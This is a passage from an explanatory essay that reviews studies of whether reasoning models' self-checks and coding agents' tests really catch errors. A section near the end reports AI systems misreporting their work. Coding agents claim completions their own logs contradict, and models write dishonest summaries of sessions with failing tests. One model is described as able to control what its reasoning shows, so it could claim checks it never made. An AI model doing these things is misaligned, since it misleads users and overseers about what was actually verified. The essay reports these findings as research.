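| Earlier answer | Next answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. By the researchers' count, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They conclude that a model's success depends mainly on its first answer.

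### How many wrong answers get repaired

A model that is usually right will produce mostly confirmatory reflections however well it checks, so the figure of over 90% confirmatory does not show that over 90% of the checks are ritual. The confirmatory label also includes cases in which the model passes a wrong answer.

A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs. Suppose that 70% of a model's first answers are right and 72.5% of its final answers are. The gain of 2.5 points sounds tiny, but only 30 answers in every 100 needed repair, so the model repaired a net 2.5 of 30, or about 8%. In general:

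net repair share = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

The share is "net" because some reflections replace right answers with wrong ones. If the model in the example also made 1% of its right answers wrong, it must have corrected 3.2 of the 30 wrong ones, or about 11%, to reach 72.5%.

Kang and colleagues don't use this measure, but they give the accuracies needed to calculate it:

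| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair share | On Math500 | On AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |
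| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |

The models corrected between 7% and 19% of their wrong first answers, averaged across the five benchmarks (the first three columns of figures). That is a low rate for checks that can take up a third of the text, but it is well above zero.

The share of reflections that correct an error can be misleadingly low even when a model fixes most of its errors. On Math500, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a wrong first answer in 39 of 500 solutions and a wrong final answer in 13, a net repair of 26, or two-thirds. It stated an answer almost seven times per solution, which makes about 2,970 reflections if the first answer in each solution is not counted. The 26 net repairs are 0.9% of those reflections. Fixing all 39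 errors, once each, would have raised the share to only 1.3%.

On AIME 2024, the same model's first answer was wrong in 176 of 960 solutions, and its reflections repaired a net 4. Perfect checking would have made about 5.6% of reflections corrective, but the net repairs equal 0.1% of reflections. A low share of corrective reflections can therefore occur with good checking, as on the other benchmark, or with nearly useless checking, as on AIME 2024.

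To repair an error, the model has to notice it and then find the right answer. When the model replaces one wrong answer with another, it may have correctly rejected the first. The repair share doesn't count these cases, so on hard problems it probably understates how many errors the model detects.

### Are the repairs on easy problems real?

A plausible explanation for the gap between Math500 and AIME is that wrong answers to easy problems are often slips that a second look would reveal, while wrong answers to hard problems may come from a mistaken idea that the model still holds when it checks. The difference was similar for the nurses, who all caught a wrong vial but mostly missed a wrong dose.

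Part of the gap may come from the measurement, though. If the model that extracted the answers misread a correct first answer, the solution would look like an error that was later repaired. Such misreadings matter most where real errors are rare, as on Math500. Kang and colleagues also counted tentative remarks such as "So the answer is 5?" as candidate answers. In some apparent repairs, the tested model may therefore have guessed early and then finished the calculation without checking.

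Another of their experiments gives a rough second estimate. They ran a small detector model on Qwen3-8B's reasoning as it was generated, and made Qwen3-8B stop and answer as soon as the detector found a first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the text that normally follows the first candidate had been correcting about 20% of errors, close to the 19% in the table. The two estimates agree less well on individual benchmarks, where the second is 54% instead of 67% on Math500 and 19% instead of 2% on AIME 2024.

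The second estimate has its own bias. If the detector mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, it cuts the model off too early, which would hurt most on long, hard problems. The overall figure for Qwen3-8B therefore looks fairly solid, but the size of the difference between easy and hard problems is uncertain.

### Models check most where they are usually right

Mistral's Magistral-Small stated an answer 9.3 times per solution on Math500 and 3.9 times on AIME 2024, which is harder. Five of the other seven models also stated more answers on Math500. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't direct their checking to where they need it.

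The incentive argument implies the opposite when training penalizes checks, and that is what happened in the REA-RL experiment, which penalized long answers. When there is little pressure to be brief, training does less to remove useless checks. Easy answers are also quick to recheck, so a model can recheck one many times in a few hundred words.

If a second check fixes half the errors on easy problems and almost none on hard ones, checking easy problems a second time is reasonable, but a fifth or sixth check is wasted.

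Models may also check their work for reasons other than the risk of error. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, often without writing it down, and reflects too much when its reasoning contradicts that guess. Removing the question from the model's input once it had begun reasoning reduced the redundant steps, and planting a guess changed how much it overthought. Such a contradiction is a reasonable cue for checking, but a poor one if the first guess is unreliable.

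### Checks in the middle of a solution

Everything so far concerns text written after a first answer. If a model catches an error on line 10 and fixes it before giving any answer, the fix counts toward the accuracy of its first answer, not as a repair.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They split solutions from four open models into steps and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label them. GPT-5 first marked the steps in which the model comments on its own reasoning, often a third or more of the total. It then separated these reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the approach to the problem, and "rechecks", which test a result the model has already written. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, with larger shares on the easier benchmarks.

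About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Long and colleagues call checking overused on this basis, but the objection to counting confirmations applies here too. At those rates, a solution with 20 rechecks would contain between one and three corrections, and a single uncorrected error can ruin a solution. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this figure without knowing how many intermediate results were wrong.

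The figure also depends on how the researchers count. For a later part of the study, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, again had GPT-5 label them, and discarded the unclear cases. About 30% of these had found or corrected an error, at least twice the rate in the first count. Some difference is unsurprising, since the second count used different problems and judged each recheck together with the text around it, but a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on either number.

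Long and colleagues then measured how much the rechecks helped. Each time a model began one, they inserted a sentence to tell it that the result needed no further checking.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

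Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which means the rechecks had been preventing about 7% to 9% of the errors the models would otherwise have made. The true figure may be higher, because the models sometimes tried to check despite the inserted sentence, or lower, if the interruption itself caused some errors.

In the selective version, a program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and intervened only if more than 80% of them had found nothing. This kept at least 70% of the reduction in length and changed average accuracy by less than a point. Two of the models gained about half a point, which is too little to be good evidence of improvement, particularly as two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The result suggests that many rechecks were unnecessary and that a crude lookup could identify them better than the model did.

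### Checking an answer against a picture

A third study, *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested five small vision-language models (2 to 7 billion parameters), which take in images as well as text. All five had been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers of several vision-language models had reported "aha moments", in which a model stops, says that it has made a mistake and starts again. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained backtracking or verification.

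Wu and colleagues' results on aha moments are mixed, although they conclude that aha moments did not improve accuracy. Accuracy on answers with an aha moment was 2 to 5 points above the model's best overall accuracy on a set of geometry problems for three of the five models, and about 3 points below it for the other two.

Neither result would be strong evidence about whether aha moments help. A model may backtrack more when a problem is hard or when it has made a mistake, so answers with aha moments could be less accurate than average even if every aha moment helped.

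The same study has better evidence on whether these models can judge their own work. Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question four times, then chose a final answer either by majority vote or by asking the model which answer was best. Voting was more accurate for all five models on one benchmark and for four of the five on the other. On geometry problems, one 3-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% with a single answer, 46.4% with voting, and 27.5% when it chose among its own answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the last score to the model's habit of solving the problem again when asked to choose.

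They also hid the picture from the model while it was choosing. On the geometry problems, this lowered accuracy by less than a point for three models and raised it by 2 to 4 points for the other two. A check that works just as well without the picture can't have been comparing the answer with the picture. On the other benchmark, which has more varied images, results varied by model, and one lost 7 points.

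All the models in these three studies are open, most have fewer than 35 billion parameters, and none is a leading model of late 2026. In Kang's data, the largest model repaired a smaller share of its errors than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so size alone doesn't seem to determine how many errors a model repairs. But this is weak evidence about how models trained a year later behave on problems that none of these could have attempted.

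### Tests written by coding agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. Software logs each action. When an agent checks its code by running a test, the check appears in the log as well as in what the agent writes in the transcript, and the test can fail even if the agent expected it to pass.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from six models near the top of a public ranking in December 2025. Each model tried to fix the same 500 reported problems in real Python projects, and a fix counted as successful if it passed a set of tests that the model had not written. The standard instructions recommended testing unusual cases but left the rest to the model.

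| Model | Wrote a test file | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many problems as the top model, while the two models that almost always wrote one ranked fourth and fifth. Agents also ran their tests more often on problems they failed to solve (6.5 times on average) than on problems they solved (4.8). These results don't mean that tests do harm, because a weaker model may need more tests and a hard problem leads to more attempts.

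Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 not to write any. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 466 problems where it had previously written none, and its output grew by about 20%. It solved 359 of the 500 problems both before and after the change. 27 problems went from unsolved to solved and another 27 from solved to unsolved, though some of that is surely ordinary variation between runs.

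This setup is close to training with a form reward, but it uses an instruction instead of a reward. GPT-5.2 wrote checks when instructed and solved no more problems. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8, and the upper end would mean solving about 14 of the 141 problems it had failed. The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one rechecks gave the models in Long's study.

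Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 solved 9 fewer. Neither drop is statistically significant. If Kimi's drop is real, writing tests prevented about 7% of the failures it would otherwise have had, but roughly doubled the input text it processed. Chen and colleagues say their results don't establish that agents do equally well without tests. Agents told not to write tests could still run a project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the experiment compared more checking with less. GPT-5.2 may have been checking all along without creating a file for it.

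The contents of the agents' test files help explain why the files make so little difference. A test can contain an assertion, which stops the program if a value is wrong, or a print statement, which only displays the value. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions and 20 such print statements per solved problem, and all five models that wrote enough tests to analyze used more print statements than assertions. A printed value exposes an error only if the model reads it and checks it against the expected value. Printing is a sensible way to find out what a program does, so many of these files may have been written more to explore the program than to check it.

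Over half of the assertions checked for one exact value, which the agent that wrote the fix had usually chosen itself. Such a test will catch a slip in the code, but if the agent has misunderstood the problem, the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the wrong fix will pass.

### Claims that the log contradicts

A log also lets readers compare what an agent says it checked with what it did, much as the Copenhagen researchers compared surgical records with video. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the log will show whether it ran them and what the results were.

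*AgentSWE* (October 2026) is a benchmark that has coding agents build other agents to a given requirement, then tests those agents on cases the builders haven't seen. The strongest builders averaged 19.1 on building an agent from scratch and 31.6 on modifying one. Recurring failures included products that appeared complete but did not work. The builders and the agents they built would also "claim completions their own records contradict". These claims are clear examples of ritual verification, because the evidence against them was already in the agents' own records.

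Models differ widely in how often they write dishonest summaries of flawed coding work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which a model must summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

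The failures appear in the session, but the person relying on the summary may not learn of them. The drop in misreporting from about two in three to about one in twenty suggests that it isn't a fixed feature of language models, and that results from older models can go out of date quickly. The newer models don't necessarily run better checks, because an agent can report honestly on a test that would never have caught the error.

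The trend has also not been all in one direction. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When instructions ask it to state something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. That finding is about honesty in general, but it could easily apply to a false report that a minor check had passed.

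The same card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Such a model could write that it is checking its work when it isn't, or check its work without mentioning it. Counting rechecks in the transcripts of models like this would therefore give weaker evidence than it does for Qwen3-8B.

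## Experiments that alter the reasoning text

A transcript can't show what a model would have answered without a check. To find out, researchers alter the text of a solution and see whether the model's answer changes. They may change the numbers in one step, swap a step for unrelated text, cut the solution short or add a word. This is easy with open models, because an experimenter can edit what the model has written so far and have it continue from there.

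### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, proposed a score for how much a single step affects the answer. They treat each sentence as a step and score it as follows:

1. Record the answer the model gives after its full solution. Call it y*.
2. Make an altered copy of the step by adding a small random offset, from −3 to 3 but never 0, to its numbers. If the step has no numbers, delete it instead.
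3. Cut the solution off just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability that the model gives to y*. Do this with the original step and again with the altered copy. The difference shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact.
4. Alter the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, and repeat the comparison. The difference now shows whether the step can lead the model to y* when the text before it is unreliable.
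5. Ignore the signs of the two differences and average them.

With C for the earlier steps, s for the step being scored, and a prime for an altered version, the True-Thinking Score is:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Suppose a model writes 17 × 24 = 408 and then checks it by adding 340 and 68. If the first line is left intact, altering the check might lower the probability that the model answers 408 from 99% to 97%. If the first line is changed to give 410, that probability might be 60% after the true check and 5% after the altered one. The score would be the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.55)/2, or 0.285. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the second comparison is needed. When the first line is correct, it already gives the answer, so altering the check has little effect.

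In a real example, the model Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then worked through it again as a check. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of cot x by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² when the earlier steps were intact and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when those steps were altered too. The score is the average of the two changes, about 3.2 × 10⁻¹², which is practically zero.

The steps before the check already ended in "cot x", which contains no numbers to alter. The model could probably read the right answer there in all four versions, so the check may look empty only because it had no wrong answer to correct.

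Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and was the largest model they tested, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. Because these percentages cover all steps, they don't measure what share of the models' checks had no effect.

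The score does help identify which text is useful. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's solutions largely preserved its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 solutions shortened this way. It then wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, a third fewer, and still got 88% right. Much of the model's usual text was therefore unnecessary for these problems, though some of what it dropped was surely not checking.

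### A check with nothing to find

A low score doesn't show that a check is a ritual, because a working check that passes a correct answer has no effect on it either:

| | Earlier work is right | Earlier work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working check | Answer stays the same | Answer is corrected |
| Ritual check | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |

Only the right-hand column separates the two. Suppose a model's first answers are wrong 5% of the time, and its checks fix 60% of those errors and never spoil a right answer. The checks then change 3% of answers, and deleting the check would not change the answer in the other 97% of solutions, even though the model checks properly every time. Long and colleagues' counts of confirmatory rechecks have the same weakness.

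The second half of the True-Thinking Score partly addresses this problem by making the earlier steps wrong. But the model wrote the check from its original steps, before the experimenters altered them. The comparison therefore shows whether a model follows a correct check that comes after wrong steps, but not whether it would have written a correct check given those wrong steps. A substantive check needs a verdict that depends on the error and affects what happens next, and the score tests only whether the check affects what happens next.

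Altering the check also makes it wrong, and a careful reader should disregard a wrong check. If a model reads "340 + 70 = 409" and still answers 408, the score is low whether the model ignored the check or noticed the bad arithmetic. A high score doesn't show that the check helped, because the score doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A check that leads the model to abandon a right answer can score as high as one that leads it to correct a wrong answer.

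To tell whether a model's check can catch errors or is only routine wording, an experimenter has to insert an error into the reasoning text and then let the model write its own check.

### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Zhao and colleagues also studied cases in which the earlier steps were wrong and the check was right, but the model followed the earlier steps and gave a wrong answer.

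They then tried to make the model use the check by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They calculated the pattern by subtracting the average activity on steps that scored zero from the average on steps that scored at least 0.9. Adding this pattern to the model's activity on the ignored check recovered the right answer in at best about 51% of these cases. In general, steering in this direction also made the model attend more to the steered step.

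In those cases, the text contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model used it only with steering. But the 51% probably overstates how often steering made the model use the check, because the researchers chose only cases with wrong answers, where any disturbance could only raise accuracy. In a related test that also started from wrong answers, adding a random pattern of the same size corrected 21% to 77% of them, depending on the model and the problems.

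The opposite test gives better evidence. The researchers took cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step and tried to make it follow that step. Their pattern changed 14% to 60% of the answers from right to wrong, while random patterns changed 2% to 22%. So the pattern seems to affect whether a model uses a step. These experiments used small models and don't show how often a model ignores a correct check in ordinary use.

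### When a model settles on an answer early

Another approach is to look for the point at which a model settles on its answer. If it settles early, the checks it writes afterward may have no effect on that answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this point in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks of math, logic, planning and science.

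A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. Li and colleagues used this technique to measure the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They also recorded whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

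The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. That isn't much, since two unrelated yes-or-no measures can easily agree half the time. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on planning problems to 91.6% for another on general knowledge questions.

The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, with 58.0% of the total, was "confabulated steps", which they describe as text the model writes after it has already committed to an answer.

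Their rule for identifying such steps is looser than that description. A step counts if the two measures disagree and the probability of the correct answer moves by less than 0.02. It can therefore count even if the model never committed, for example when the correct answer has appeared in the text but its internal probability stays low. The researchers estimate that about 85% of confabulated steps came from solutions in which the model did not commit at least two steps before stating the answer. In some of those solutions, the model may have committed one step before, but it is unclear how much of the 58% came after commitment.

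### Was the stable answer built in?

Li and colleagues considered the objection that confabulated steps might be genuine checks. They examined 1,704 of these steps from 314 solutions and found that the committed answer did not change during any of them. They argue that if the model had really been checking, it would have revised its answer at least occasionally.

But they had selected these steps because each one barely changed the probability of the correct answer. That probability averaged 0.85 in this sample and was above 0.8 in two-thirds of the steps. A step that starts at 0.8 and moves the probability by less than 0.02 leaves the correct answer far ahead of any other. Each solution had about five such steps on average, which together could shift the probability by only about 0.1. If a check had found an error and changed the answer, the probability would have changed sharply, and the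 step would not have counted as confabulated. So the finding that the answer never changed largely follows from how they selected the steps.

The selection rule doesn't fully explain why the changes were so small. About 90% of the steps moved the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.001, a twentieth of what the rule allowed. But when that probability is already high, a working check should leave it high.

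A replacement test avoids this circularity because it changes the text. In 1,733 solutions, the researchers replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem, left the rest alone and asked the model for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

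This is reasonable evidence that the final answer doesn't depend much on what the selected steps say. But even a random step accounted for only 2 points of accuracy, presumably because the model could still read the rest of the solution, which often included the answer. The average also combines opposite effects. Replacing the step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a benchmark about tracking objects as they change places and lowered it by 8.8 points on the logic benchmark PrOntoQA.

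In another test, the researchers cut solutions off at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. However, they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, which biased the comparison in its favor. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and there was none on math or graduate-level science. Neither test included an error for the model to find, so the tests can't rule out that the model was checking.

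### Confidence and second thoughts

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied early commitment in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They tried to predict each model's final answer from a partial solution in three ways: using a probe (a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity), making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read the text so far. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model is confident of an answer that can't yet be inferred from its text, and they call that text performative.

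The text was more performative on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, than on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the solution went on, so a difference near zero means that the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the two benchmarks, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

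Two of DeepSeek-R1's solutions show the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% from the start. On a question about Python, it first favored an answer that fit an older version of the language. At step 38 it noticed the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

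The second example is clearly a substantive check. The first could be a ritual, but confidence alone doesn't make it one. A nurse who is certain she has the right patient may still notice a different name on the wristband.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in solutions where the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that these steps reflect real uncertainty.

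The difference supports this, but the paper's summary that second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in solutions with large shifts in confidence is too strong, because a confident model still wrote them in one step out of 50. The comparison also involves some selection. If a second thought changes the model's answer, the probe usually won't have been confident of the final answer from the start, which excludes the solution from the confident group.

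If checks cause changes of mind, or changes of mind prompt checks, the two should occur close together. The researchers did not consistently find this. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common just after a large shift in the probe's confidence on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift, as they would if writing them helped cause it. The results also depended heavily on how many steps apart the two events could be and still count as close.

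Cutting the text after commitment tests whether it is useful. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that loss would raise the error rate from 10% to 12.7%, which means the missing text would have prevented about a fifth of the errors the model makes without it.

Early confidence does the most harm when it is misplaced. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) examines cases in which Qwen3-8B misjudged steps in solutions it had been asked to verify. When the model passed a wrong step, its written check tended to repeat the faulty working instead of recalculating it. When it rejected a correct step, it had often treated a matter of style as an error. The researchers suspect that the model's internal state already contains the verdict before it writes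 the check, and steering corrected the verdict in their examples. These selected failures don't show how common the problem is, but in some of them the check missed a real error. That is much better evidence of an empty check than finding that a check had little influence on a right answer.

### The same error in a model's own text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 open models that don't normally write a long reasoning trace would catch errors. Each model saw the same wrong answer or faulty solution in the user's message and, separately, at the start of its own reply, as though it had just written it. In a third version, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. In all three versions, the model then wrote its own response.

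The table shows how often the models went on to reach the right answer:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems with a planted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems with real errors by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as:

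blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For the grade-school problems, this is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. The average over all models and problem sets was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models could correct most of the same errors in a user's message.

The models may have been able to recognize their own errors, though. A model may stop writing because its reply already contains a complete answer, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Under either explanation, the model didn't check when checking could have helped.

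Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no arithmetic and no hint about the error, yet it led the models to find and fix errors they would otherwise have left alone. This is the best evidence in these studies that words associated with checking can prompt a real check. It also complicates the incentive argument, which relies on the idea that a model can easily add a checking phrase without checking anything.

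The experiment doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because every reply that ended in "Wait" contained an error. The word might also lead models to abandon right answers. About half of the trivial questions ask for the larger or smaller of two numbers, so switching to the other number was enough to be right. The results on the longer problems are more convincing, since rejecting the first answer there doesn't supply the correct one.

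In a small test, Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" after a model's finished solutions, whether right or wrong, on 40 problems per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 27.5% to 77.5% on logical deduction. But Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA, so it must have lost at least 9 of its 35 right answers. Some of the gains may not have come from checking. Llama rose from 0% to 40% on four-option science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, so many of its first solutions probably gave no usable answer.

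Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction data he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large sets of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the grade-school problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

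Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text. Most leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about them.

The tested model had also not made the inserted errors itself. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum for the share of their own errors that they knew enough to catch. For many of the rest, the models may not have known the right answer, in which case prompting them to check again would be unlikely to help.

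## Training models to show checking

Tsui's fine-tuning result suggests that a model can learn to correct its own errors by imitating text that contains checks. In several other training experiments, supplying or rewarding checking text made models more accurate, but researchers who examined the source of the gain found that little of it came from corrected answers.

### Imitating longer checks

Kang and colleagues tested whether a model corrects itself more after training on examples with more checking. They took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut each solution after the first answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote the solution then continued it from each cut so that the text didn't end abruptly. The researchers trimmed the six training sets to 28 million tokens each. Solutions with six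 answers are longer, so that set covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set with one answer.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. On average, models trained on the six-answer examples were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the one-answer examples. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the six-answer models wrote 5,636 more tokens per solution after their first answer.

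The examples may explain why reflection added so little. Every cut version had to end in the right answer, so the text after the first answer almost always confirmed it. The examples therefore included few corrections of wrong answers.

Kang and colleagues therefore also trained models on examples with corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed right answers, and they varied the proportion of each type. When all the examples contained a correction, the Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% when none did. For the Qwen model, the figures were 3.6% and 4.1%. Accuracy didn't rise with the share of corrections either.

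One possible reason is that imitation also makes the model more likely to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction. It could learn to write a mistake and then fix it without learning which of its own answers are mistakes.

It is less clear why the first answers improved. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated solutions expose the model to several ways to solve a problem. The models may also have learned to catch slips before giving a first answer. But the text before the first answer stayed about the same length, so it probably contained few extra checks.

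Reinforcement learning also improved first answers much more than later reflection. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. These figures understate any improvement in checking, because better first answers leave fewer errors to fix. For example, if first-answer accuracy rose from 60% to 67.7% and the gain from reflection rose from 3 points to 3.1, that gain would rise from 7.5% to 9.6% of first-answer errors.

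### Good checks in failed solutions

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked what a model must already be able to write for reinforcement learning to work well. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

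After the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of similar size about 30%. The Qwen model had checked results and abandoned failing approaches much more often from the start. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned fresh copies of the Llama model on different kinds of examples, written mostly by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before repeating the reinforcement learning:

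- Examples that combined checking, backtracking and other strategies brought Llama to about Qwen's level.
- Examples with the same strategies but only wrong final answers worked equally well.
- Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens in place of reasoning, left it at about 30% to 35%.

The placeholder examples were as long as those with strategies, so length alone can't explain the improvement. Examples with wrong final answers could still contain real checks. A player who works out that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high, has checked a result even if the attempt later fails. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stock phrases such as "I have verified this" would have helped.

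Countdown also suits checking unusually well, because the player can easily compare each total with the target. Late in training, the Qwen model stopped writing comments on its totals and just tried one combination after another until it found a solution, though it was presumably still comparing each total with the target.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model may need such behaviors from the start to make good use of longer reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the runs Kou and colleagues examined, in which models that hardly ever wrote "wait" still improved greatly. Those models may have used other words when checking, or their math problems may have required less trial and error than Countdown does.

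The two fine-tuning studies partly support the objection that writing is computing. Text that contains checks can make a model more accurate, and filler of the same length doesn't have the same effect. However, in Kang's experiment accuracy rose mostly because first answers improved, so developers can't conclude from a rise in accuracy after adding checking text that the model is catching more errors.

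### Requiring a second attempt

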